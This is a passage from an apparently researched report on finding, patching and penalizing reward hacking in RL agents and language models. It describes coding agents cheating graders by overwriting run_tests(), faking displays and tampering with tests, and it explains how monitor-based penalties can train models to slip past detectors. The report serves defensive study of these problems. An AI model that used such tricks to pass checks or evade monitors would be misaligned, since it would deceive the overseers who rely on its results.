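When two explanations are plausible, the best test is one where they predict different results. For the language model that turned every story into a wedding party, developers could compare the original ratings of weddings with those of, say, birthdays. If people had rated them equally, their preferences would be an unlikely cause, and the grader would be a more likely one.

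Sometimes a simple observation is enough. To find out whether the Q\*bert agent lost a life when it lured Coily off the pyramid, anyone with a recording could compare the number of lives before and after the jump.

### What the agent can reveal

Developers can also study the agent itself. This can help them find what triggers the exploit or explain why training favored it, but it usually does not show why the environment rewards the exploit, because that depends on how the environment works. The Q\*bert network, for example, received only images of the screen. A perfect account of how the network worked might show which images made it jump, but could not show what the game was writing to memory, because the network never had that information.

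One of the simplest methods is to plot where the agent goes. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this at the game company Electronic Arts, in a small test level where one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops players from walking through it. A scripted agent followed routes that the developers had marked as walkable and never tried the wall. A trained agent learned to walk through it, and a heat map of its positions clearly showed the shortcut.

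Bergdahl and colleagues had removed the collision mesh themselves, so they already knew the cause. If they had not, they could have used the map to find which wall to inspect. A map would be much less useful for a bug like the one in Q\*bert, where the agent's position is easy to see and the fault is probably somewhere in memory.

Researchers have also developed many elaborate ways to explain a trained agent's behavior. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected an action. Reward decomposition shows how much each part of the reward contributed to the agent's choices. Other methods turn the policy into a decision tree that people can read, or pick out short clips of the agent's most important moments. It is unclear how much any of these methods helps someone fix a faulty agent.

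Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, propose a way to find out. Their paper, published in August 2026, describes a planned benchmark and has no results yet. A language model acting as a programmer would receive a deliberately broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, which it could use as often as its budget allowed. It would then try to repair the agent. The score is

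$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where each $P$ is the agent's performance on the task. If the broken agent earns 20, the original earns 100 and the repaired one earns 80, the score is 0.75.

The plan includes nine planted faults across three environments: a small treasure hunt, a data center's cooling system and a network of traffic lights. Three of the faults involve reward hacking, such as traffic lights that switch back and forth in a way that increases the flow per second but lengthens the queues. Others include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and an agent trained in summer that has to work in winter.

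Rachum and colleagues also plan two comparisons, one in which the programmer gets no explanation method and one in which it gets a plain description of the fault. Each combination of fault and method needs at least six runs, so even with three explanation methods the benchmark would take 270 repair attempts.

The researchers predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. In the treasure hunt, for example, one fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. A saliency map might correctly show that the agent pays most attention to the small treasures, but that would be a symptom of the fault. A programmer who saw the map might spend hours on the network's vision, when the mistake was a single number in the environment.

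Rachum and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether explanations help. In a 2021 study, researchers hid the position of a Space Invaders agent's own ship from it. When they showed non-experts altered game situations in which the agent would have acted differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent. But in a 2023 benchmark of explanations for language models, no explanation method helped another model predict behavior better than it could without an explanation.

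Developers could learn something useful about debugging agents from the planned benchmark, but less about unexplained exploits. It measures whether the repair works, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer may find a repair without understanding the cause. They considered grading the diagnosis too, but expected such judgments to be subjective. Their score also requires a clean version of the task for comparison, which developers may not have if the flaw has been in the environment from the beginning.

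### Written reasoning and interpretability tools

A language model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that changes in how developers build models could make the method less useful.

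For someone investigating an exploit, the most valuable sentence is one in which the model identifies the flaw, like the OpenAI model's remark about how little its tests checked. A developer can open the tests and see whether the remark is true, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

A model's account of its own motives is harder to check. The text may also contain no useful clue, and this may become more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than UK AISI had expected.

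Interpretability tools examine the activity inside a network, so they don't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools for investigating incidents because investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to the decision. The need is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

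These tools are still far from giving a complete explanation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier.

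Developers should treat the output of an interpretability tool as a hypothesis. If the output suggests that a coding agent was responding to the name of a test file, they can rename the file and run the agent again. If the behavior continues, the hypothesis was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. If it stops, they have evidence that the name affected the agent, but they still need to read the test to find out why cheating on it earned reward.

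Learned graders are an exception to the division between agent and environment, because they are part of the environment but are also neural networks. An interpretability tool could therefore, in principle, help find the mechanism behind an exploit. For example, it might show whether a judge that approves an empty answer has first worked out its own solution, as Zhao and colleagues suspect.

### When to stop

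An investigation has succeeded when developers can turn the exploit on and off by changing only the suspected flaw, and when their explanation correctly predicts new cases. They should also be able to explain why the exploit sometimes fails. This is enough to repair the flaw, but to search for similar mistakes elsewhere, they also need to know how it got into the environment. Finding out why the agent learned to use the flaw is a separate investigation, which requires saved copies of the agent from earlier in training.

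Developers can easily spend too long shrinking an input. In one experiment, Zeller and Hildebrandt started with a million random characters that crashed a program called FLEX. After 494 tests, 2,122 characters were left. The algorithm then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character, so a developer could have stopped after the first 494 with almost the same result.

Developers can stop investigating once they understand the cause well enough to fix it. If they know that a score counter overflows and can show that a larger counter fixes it, they probably don't need to know which sequence of jumps fills it fastest. They should also stop, at least for now, if they can't reproduce the exploit or if none of the remaining explanations leads to a practical test. Setting a time limit at the start helps, because developers can always find a reason to spend another day on an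 interesting bug.

An unfinished investigation can still be useful, as Thompson and Layzell's work on the tone detector was. If the developers keep the recording, the shortest trigger they found, and a list of causes they ruled out, someone with a better tool or a new idea can continue where they stopped.

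## Patching the environment

A patch changes the environment so that an exploit stops earning reward. How much developers need to know beforehand depends on the patch, as the yellow mold trick in NetHack shows. A *repair* would remove the flaw by making the success check look up which character is really next to the agent instead of which one appears to be there. A *block* leaves the faulty check in place but prevents the agent from exploiting it, as when Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting successes while the agent was hallucinating. A *general change* requires no knowledge of the mold. The agent waited on the first level for thousands of turns, so a much shorter time limit would have made the exploit less effective, though it would also have cut off some legitimate searches for the Oracle.

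### Repairing a score counter

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of underground rooms. Points are so far apart that most agents used to learn very little. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a method that largely solved the game by saving the promising situations it had reached, returning to them, and exploring from there. Its agents played well enough to run into a bug that no earlier agent had come close to triggering.

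The game's score rolls over when it passes a million, like the odometer of an old car. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that connects agents to Atari games, then treats the sudden drop as a loss. Suppose the score is 999,900 and the agent earns 200 points. The counter now shows 100, so the reward is

$$100 - 999{,}900 = -999{,}800$$

when it should be +200. This bug punished good play, so it was not an exploit. But training responds to a false penalty as readily as to a false reward, and this one would have taught an agent to stop just short of a million.

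Ecoffet and colleagues knew the mechanism, so they could fix the error directly. Agents with extra information about rooms and keys then averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. When the researchers also removed the time limit, one agent frequently scored more than 40 million.

They describe this repair for only one game, but their results suggest that the flaw is more common. In eight other games, including Q\*bert, the average best score from Go-Explore's initial search was between 996,000 and 1,000,000, as one would expect if their score counters also roll over at a million and the search keeps the best total from before the drop. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already found rollovers in two of the eight, Asterix and Video Pinball, and in another game, Defender. In Asterix, their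 agent's reported score climbed to a million and then jumped around at random, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly.

### Blocking the way to a flaw

Montezuma's Revenge had a second bug in ALE. An agent on its last life could not move on to the next level, although the original game allows this. One version of Go-Explore repeatedly hit this bug because it had learned to sacrifice lives. Dying carried no penalty and was a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room, so the agent often reached the treasure room at the end of the level on its last life.

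Ecoffet and colleagues ended the episode at the first death. Under this rule, an agent that is still playing always has lives left, so it can't trigger the bug. They do not say what in ALE caused the bug, but knowing what triggered it was enough to prevent it.

The block also changed the game, because the agent could no longer use its spare lives. Ecoffet and colleagues write that this avoids the bug without making the game simpler, which seems right, since the agent now has to do everything in one life. But Toromanoff and colleagues advise against ending training episodes at the first death, because it teaches agents to avoid dying and gives them an unfair advantage over agents that train on full games. A team that uses such a block should therefore report it and avoid comparing its scores with those from unmodified games.

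The StarCraft team also used a block when it changed the boundary logic so that agents could no longer hand the battle to the game's built-in player by leaving their area. Dharna and colleagues mention penalizing the handover as an alternative, but agents could still have left, and the team would have had to choose a large enough penalty, which the boundary change did not require. For example, if handing over control raised the expected reward by 5, agents would still do better by leaving under a penalty of 3. The penalty needed would also change as the agents became better at fighting.

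When the environment includes the real world, a block may have to be much broader. Suppose a model has live internet access during its tests and keeps getting around its restrictions and acting on real websites. Its developers could cut off internet access for all their tests. If the cut-off held, it would protect websites during those tests from every workaround the model might find, including ones nobody has thought of. But the tests could no longer measure how the model behaves on the live internet, which is where the problem appeared.

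### Changes that need no diagnosis

Some emulator bugs stop a game without ending it. Toromanoff and colleagues found that BattleZone consistently got stuck in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor finished the episode. Yar's Revenge also got stuck, but less often. A single stuck episode could ruin a training run.

Other researchers had avoided the problem, often without noticing it, by ending every episode after 5 or 30 minutes. But a fixed limit distorts the results of good agents. In an easy game such as Atlantis, an agent that never dies scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5, and all strong agents end up with nearly the same score.

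Toromanoff and colleagues instead ended an episode after five minutes without any reward, and otherwise let it run for up to 100 hours. This dealt with both stuck games without anyone having to find either bug. It also ended episodes in which the agent had learned to do nothing, such as Tennis episodes in which it does not serve because playing loses more points than it wins. The researchers had found the stuck games by chance and thought other games probably had similar faults, which is a good reason to use a rule that covers all of them.

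But the rule can't stop an exploit that keeps scoring points. In Bank Heist, the agent found that bonuses reappeared when it changed levels, and it collected the same one over and over until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in four other games. The boat in CoastRunners and the blinking platforms in Q\*bert would also have passed the five-minute test. A fixed 30-minute limit at least caps the points from such a loop, whereas a 100-hour limit lets it run 200 times as long.

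Toromanoff and colleagues also suggest handling score rollovers with a general rule that ignores any reward below −1,000. None of the 61 games they tested has a legitimate reward that low. The agent gets no credit for the few points it earned at the moment of the rollover, but the rule works even in games where nobody has found the bug yet.

#### Random delays

Randomness can break exploits that depend on exact timing. The usual method for Atari games is *sticky actions*. At each step, there is a 25 percent chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to a human player pressing a button slightly too early or too late.

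Suppose that an exploit needs $k$ changes of action, each at exactly the right step. If the agent has only one try and can't correct a mistake, the chance of success is

$$0.75^k,$$

which is 5.6 percent for ten changes and 0.3 percent for twenty. An agent that watches the screen can often recover or try again, so the real chance may be much higher. Sticky actions do little against an exploit like the one in CoastRunners, where being slightly late for one lap hardly matters.

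The random wait at the start of each Q\*bert test episode is an older method. It creates only about 30 different openings, and after each one the game is as predictable as before. Sticky actions might have made the Q\*bert bug rarer, but the researchers did not try them.

General changes to an environment also affect agents that aren't using an exploit. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, a leading algorithm, with sticky actions and two other stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent of the human world record. Some of that drop may be due to strategies that relied on a perfectly predictable game, but some of it is due to the task being harder.

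#### A style check

A general change can also protect a learned grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, describes a training run in which a language model judged parts of the agent's work. In some search tasks, the correct solution contained only one action that changed anything. The agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to approve wrong answers.

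The developers added the same check of response style to every task. In follow-up runs, the check stopped the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking. They do not explain why code confused the judge, but the check worked anyway because a sensible answer to these tasks doesn't look like a block of code.

#### Fresh test cases

A coding agent can pass known tests by storing their answers, so developers often grade it on tests it has never seen. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, measured how well this works. For each of 154 hard programming problems, they gave agents a folder with the problem, some of the tests and the program that ran them. They held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

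The results for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, show the limits of the method. On the 145 problems with fair tests, it wrote seven solutions that passed the visible tests by storing answers or using a rule that did not solve the problem. The hidden tests caught four and missed three. They also rejected two honest attempts, which were either too slow for a large input or wrong in an unusual case.

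Rejecting those two attempts was correct because the code did not fully work, but treating them as cheating would be a mistake. The three misses are more worrying because they used a shortcut that worked on both sets of tests. It worked because the problem's test cases were badly distributed and the hidden tests came from the same collection. Fresh tests catch stored answers, but they share any gaps in the process that produced them, as GSO's shuffled lists did.

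### What agents find after a patch

OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In the first version, the playing area had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and kept running, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it, presumably in case the agents found a way out.

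For a while, the agents then behaved as everybody had hoped. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over walls. With more training, the seekers learned to surf on boxes, using the rule that let them push themselves along in midair. The hiders learned to push the ramps into a corner at just the right angle to slide them through the outer wall and out of reach.

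The surfing flaw had been in the simulator from the start, but the seekers had no reason to use it while the hiders were running away. Once the first patch stopped that, the agents used more of the simulator, including its faults. The ramp trick seems to have depended on the patch, because an endless playing area has no corner to push a ramp into.

The same thing can happen when the environment that needs patching is a neural network. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, so KataGo was the attacking program's environment. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attacker won more than 97 percent of its games, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. It exploited a flaw in KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not react until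 it was too late.

Nobody could say exactly what in KataGo's network caused the mistake, so its developers retrained it on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Retraining helped against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat the patched KataGo in 91 percent of games. The researchers then tried several rounds of training against new attackers, and the last attacker still won 81 percent of games. They also tested a program with a different type of network, in case it didn't share the weakness, but it lost 78 percent of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, so retraining had taught KataGo to handle particular examples of the flaw without removing it.

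### Hardening code environments

Developers of coding tasks have recently begun to look for exploits before training starts, a practice they call hardening. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much hardening is needed by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

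Many of these tasks had several unrelated flaws. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display, and by replacing the program that reports the screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Checking that the reporting program was genuine would have stopped only the last of these.

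Zhong and colleagues therefore automated the whole cycle of finding and fixing exploits, using language models in three roles:

1. The *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful attempt and changes the grader to reject it.
3. The *solver* tries to do the task honestly. If the new grader rejects its work, the change is undone.
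4. The hacker attacks the new grader, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

The hacker could read the grader's code, which real agents usually can't. This helped a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find later without the code.

The results depended heavily on the benchmark. On KernelBench, the GPU benchmark, Zhong and colleagues collected exploits from public reports and told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry them out. Its success rate fell from 62 percent to 0. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. When the same model had to find its own exploits, its success rate fell from 76 percent to 0 on KernelBench and from 39 to 17 percent on Terminal Bench.

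KernelBench was probably easier to patch because the tasks Zhong and colleagues used all share one grader, so a fix for one task works for the others. The final grader for the first KernelBench task contained code from 13 other tasks and none that the fixer had written for the first task. Terminal Bench tasks share some basic test code, but each also has its own checks, which can be wrong in different ways.

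#### One repair or many

In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) began with a general change that put the agent and the grader in separate sandboxes. The agent could not access the grader's sandbox, and only the files needed for grading moved between the two. They then ran the cycle of attacks and repairs.

Separating the agent from the grader does not always prevent an exploit. In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the system first copied the agent's entire working folder to the grader, and any tests the agent put in that folder replaced the real ones. The fixer then limited the transfer to the one file the agent was supposed to change.

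The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts. In the two middle rows, the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single repair. In the "checked" version, a repair had to pass a review, accept known good solutions and let a new solver complete the task.

| State of the environment | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating without hints | Cheating with known exploits | Cheating with the grader's code |
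|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate grader | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| One repair, checked | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| One repair, unchecked | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Repeated repairs, checked | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separating the grader stopped most of the known exploits, even though the system had no information about them. It did almost nothing against a model that could read the grader's code, because that model could look for new flaws in what remained. Repeated repairs helped more than a single one, but a model with the code still succeeded in nearly two thirds of its attempts. That is a harsh test, since agents do not normally see the code. But stronger models have appeared since Opus 5 and may be able to guess more of what a grader checks.

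Hardening can work much better when cheating is less common to begin with. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of measures cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, while the task success rate stayed at about 83 percent. Of the individual measures, stronger protection of the grader reduced exploits the most, by 41.5 percent, followed by limiting access to files, at 36.9 percent. An agent blocked from one exploit may use another, so testing a measure alone can understate its value as part of a set.

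#### Patches that reject honest work

The unchecked repair in the table blocked more cheating than the checked one, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 94.4 to 83.0 percent. A grader that rejects every attempt blocks all cheating but is useless, and a fixer that sees only exploits has nothing to keep it from pushing the grader in that direction.

Zhong and colleagues had this problem on KernelBench. To save time, they checked each repair with one reference solution instead of a solver that wrote new ones. The reference didn't use a standard function for compiling GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function along with the real exploits.

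Rejecting honest work may also encourage cheating. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems with unfair tests. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for the input 1 the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, stored test answers in its code on four of these nine problems and on one of the 145 fair ones. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the agents were not training at the time. But the result makes sense, because an honest solution to an unfair problem almost always fails. In training, a patch that rejects honest solutions would make any remaining exploit the easiest way to earn reward.

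### Testing a patch

The quickest way to test a patch is to replay the saved trigger and check that it no longer earns reward. This only shows that the patch stops that one recording, so developers should also try small variations, such as a longer pause or a different route to the same place.

After patching an environment, developers have to check that it still rewards good work. *Gaia2* tests its grader by changing correct solutions in ways that should or should not affect the grader's decision, then checking that the decision changes only when it should. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) applies a similar rule when repairing coding tasks, accepting a new test only if the known correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it.

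Skipping the comparison with a correct solution can also make an environment look more exploitable than it is. In that audit, an attacking model seemed to have found exploits for 14 tasks, but three of those tasks accepted only the correct fix. Across three runs, a model that had not seen the correct fix produced 91 supposed exploits, 28 of which were the correct fix. Patching the environment to block those 28 would have blocked legitimate solutions.

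#### Retraining from scratch

Replays can't show whether training will find another way to exploit the same flaw. To find out, developers have to train new agents in the patched environment, starting from random parameters or, for a language model, from a copy saved before it found the exploit. Continuing to train the old agent is a useful extra test because it will probably try actions similar to the old exploit, but its habits may also keep it from finding other routes that a new agent would find.

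One clean run is weak evidence, since luck affects what training finds. Suppose that each new run has a probability $p$ of finding an exploit, and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

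Statisticians call this the rule of three. If $n$ independent runs contain no exploit, developers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. The approximation is poor for small $n$, where the exact formula is better:

| Runs without an exploit | Exact upper limit | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

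The Q\*bert bug turned up in one of three training runs. If a developer patched the game and the bug did not appear in three new runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63 percent, so the result would not show that the patch had helped. If the original rate was one in three, the developer would need eight clean runs to bring the chance of seeing no exploit by luck below 5 percent, since $(2/3)^8 \approx 0.04$. Toromanoff and colleagues report that training an Atari agent takes about a week on one graphics processor, so eight runs in a row would take about two months.

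A thousand episodes played by one new agent all come from the same policy, so they show how often that agent uses an exploit but give little evidence of what the agent from the next training run will find.

The rule also helps in interpreting hardening experiments. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks before hardening, and that it failed all three attempts on 201 of them afterward. This is a large improvement, but three failures are weak evidence about any single task. An exploit that works in 30 percent of attempts would fail all three about a third of the time, because $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. Pooling the 603 failed attempts doesn't solve this problem, because the 201 tasks were selected because every attempt on them failed.

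Even a long series of clean attempts can miss a flaw. In one KernelBench task, a hacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own code, and recorded a 93,862-fold speedup. Zhong and colleagues also made 49 attempts in which the hacker could not see the grader's code, and none used this trick. By the rule of three, its rate in such attempts is probably below about 6 percent. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, 49 attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of finding the trick, but a training run with 10,000 episodes would almost certainly find it.

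## Penalizing the behavior

A penalty leaves the flaw in place but reduces the reward the agent gets for exploiting it. Developers only need a detector that can recognize the exploit, and this may be a simple rule or another model. A penalty is therefore often the quickest response to an exploit that nobody can explain.

### When the exploit still pays

Let $R$ be the score that the grader records for an episode, and let $D$ be 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. With a fixed penalty $P$, the agent trains on

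$$R' = R - P\,D.$$

Suppose that the exploit records a score of $X$ and an honest attempt records $H$ on average. The detector fires on a share $d$ of exploit episodes (the detection rate) and a share $f$ of honest ones (the false-alarm rate). After penalties, the exploit earns $X - dP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $H - fP$. As long as $d$ is larger than $f$, the exploit still pays when

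$$X - dP > H - fP, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P < \frac{X - H}{d - f}.$$

If the detector fires equally often on both, no penalty is large enough.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide realistic numbers. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, and the model could get the full 3.5 by overwriting the tests. Around the time this exploit usually took over, the model could solve about 35 percent of the problems. An honest attempt was therefore worth about $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 = 1.55$. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, the averages are

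$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 1.55 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work now pays better, and any penalty above 2.44 would have been enough.

But that average is taken across problems, while training compared 16 answers to the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. On a problem that the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and loses 0.3 to false alarms, leaving 0.2, while the exploit still earns 0.8. With this detector and penalty, the two earn the same when the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and the exploit earns more on anything harder.

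The table shows the smallest penalty that removes the agent's gain from the exploit. For the judge, a much larger language model called Qwen3 235B, the table uses the rates Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Detector | Exploits flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Penalty needed if the model solves 35% | Penalty needed if it solves none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.95 | 3.00 |
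| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 2.44 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.06 | 4.70 |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 4.88 | 7.50 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | None works | None works |

The main experiments actually used a penalty of 3, so even if the model had never learned to fool the judge, the exploit would still have earned very slightly more reward.

A larger penalty also punishes honest answers more when the detector flags them by mistake. With the 70 percent detector and a penalty of 7.5, 30 percent of correct, honest answers would set off a false alarm and score −4, while a wrong answer that isn't flagged scores 0.5. Random false alarms mostly add noise and slow learning, but if they fall on a particular kind of honest answer, such as code with long comments, training will steer the agent away from that kind of answer.

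False alarms also outnumber correct detections while the exploit is rare. If 1 episode in 1,000 contains the exploit and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it flags about 50 honest episodes for every exploit, so nearly all the penalties fall on honest work.

Developers can instead discard flagged episodes, so that a false alarm removes only one episode from training. But exploits the detector misses keep their full score, and those it catches never count against the behavior. If the detector misses 10 percent of exploit episodes, training still reinforces the exploit in that 10 percent. Discarding can greatly slow the spread of an exploit, but it doesn't make the exploit score lower than honest work.

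### A detector that knows only the symptom

The calculation so far treats the detection rate as fixed, but training can change it. Suppose the exploit has two variants. The detector flags the common one 95 percent of the time and the rare one 10 percent of the time, and the rare one makes up 1 percent of exploit episodes. Developers who test the detector will measure a detection rate of about 94 percent. With a penalty of 3, the common variant earns 0.65 and the rare one earns 3.2, while an honest attempt earns about 1.4. Training will eliminate the common variant and spread the rare one, and the detection rate will fall toward 10 percent.

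The effect is strongest when the model already uses the exploit routinely. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem use it and the detector misses one. The 15 flagged answers score 0.5 each and the missed one scores 3.5, so the average is 0.69. The missed answer is 2.81 above the average, while each of the others is only 0.19 below it. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever was different about the missed answer. If the detector missed it by chance, there is nothing useful to learn. If the answer contained a reassuring comment that misled the detector, training reinforces the comment together with the exploit.

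Knowing how an exploit works helps a lot in penalizing it. For the yellow mold trick in NetHack, a detector could flag every success that occurs while the agent is hallucinating, regardless of how the agent reached that state. For the Q\*bert bug, the researchers could have described only what they saw, such as blinking platforms or a level that never ended. A detector that flagged games stuck on the first level would miss an agent that collected points for a few minutes and then returned the game to normal by jumping onto the floating disc, a method players discovered later.

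Rule-based detectors for coding agents have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* warns that its rules may miss exploits that future models invent. A developer who understands an exploit well enough to write a reliable detector can often repair the flaw instead. Penalties are therefore most tempting when the developer doesn't understand the exploit, which is also when a reliable detector is hardest to write.

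### The vanishing key in Montezuma's Revenge

Penalizing an unexplained exploit can still work if the detector is narrow and the search has little chance to get around it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) built such a penalty after finding a new bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Their method explores the game without training a policy. It runs 128 copies of the game in groups and plays a short burst of mostly random moves in each. If the explorer loses a life in one copy, the method replaces that copy with a clone of the best surviving copy in its group. The best copy is the one with the highest score, and ties go to the copy in the least familiar situation. At regular intervals, the method also resets each group to its best copy. A bug that awards points is therefore a serious problem, because a single copy that triggers it can become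 the ancestor of all the others.

The bug is in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. The explorer jumps left from a rope on the right side of the room and lands against the platform where the skull patrols. If the explorer is carrying a key, the key disappears and the score goes up. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so the explorer can fetch it and repeat the trick forever without leaving the level.

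Mhammedi and Cohan describe what triggers the bug but give no cause in the game's code. In normal play, a key disappears and earns points when it opens a door, so perhaps the game mistakes the platform for a door. That is only a guess. They dealt with the bug by looking at the screen, using a check that runs only when the score has just gone up:

1. *Is the explorer in the middle room?* The program cuts a 20-by-20-pixel square out of the current image, from a place that looks different in every other room. It compares the square with saved examples from the middle room on different levels. If the distance between their pixel values is small enough, the answer is yes.
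2. *Has the explorer just jumped off the rope?* The program takes the last four images and looks only at the area around the rope. It finds the largest change in any pixel from one image to the next. A big change suggests a sudden movement, such as a jump.

If both answers are yes, the program marks that copy of the game as dead. In the next round, it replaces the dead copy with a clone of one that hasn't used the bug, and the search continues from there.

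False alarms do little harm in this setup because the search only loses one of its 128 copies for a moment, but missed exploits could do much more. If touching the platform with a key is the real trigger, a copy that reached the platform without using the rope would pass the second test, collect the points and become the best in the group.

The check also couldn't flag every repeated trip for the key, because that would have penalized a different strategy that looks similar. After the search, Mhammedi and Cohan used reinforcement learning to train agents from the best runs it found. Some of the highest-scoring agents moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to return. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a feature of the game, because some levels can't be finished without collecting that key several times.

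The image check applied only to the search. The later training used the game's original rewards, so nothing in it discouraged agents from using the bug if they rediscovered it. The runs found by the search averaged 98,249 points, and the trained agents averaged 196,312.

### Testing penalties on a coding model

Wong and colleagues ran the most thorough test of penalties so far. They told the model in each problem that a function called `run_tests()` would check its answer. If the answer defined its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real tests. Some answers defined a version that did nothing, and others defined one that printed the results without checking them.

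Developers who know this mechanism could write a one-line rule that flags any answer containing a new `run_tests()`. Wong and colleagues deliberately gave their main detectors less information, which makes the experiment a good model of an exploit that nobody has explained. One kind of detector was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and they trained it on examples from other tasks. The other was the judge, which received a general description of reward hacking but no mention of this loophole.

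In December 2025, the same researchers had published encouraging preliminary results. Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09 percent of answers. After training without any countermeasure, it used the exploit in about 79 percent. Penalizing answers flagged by a perfect detector kept the rate near zero without harming the model's coding. Penalties also worked in all three runs with a probe that was only about 80 percent accurate during training. Discarding flagged answers was less reliable. The exploit took over in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with a judge, even though penalties based on the same judge's verdicts gave some protection.

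The 2026 experiments used ten runs for each condition and trained for twice as long, and the results were much worse. The exploit took over in every run without a detector and in most runs with a penalty from the probe or the judge. The number of runs only partly explains the change. The earlier probe had been trained on examples of this exploit, while the standard probe in the new experiments had not.

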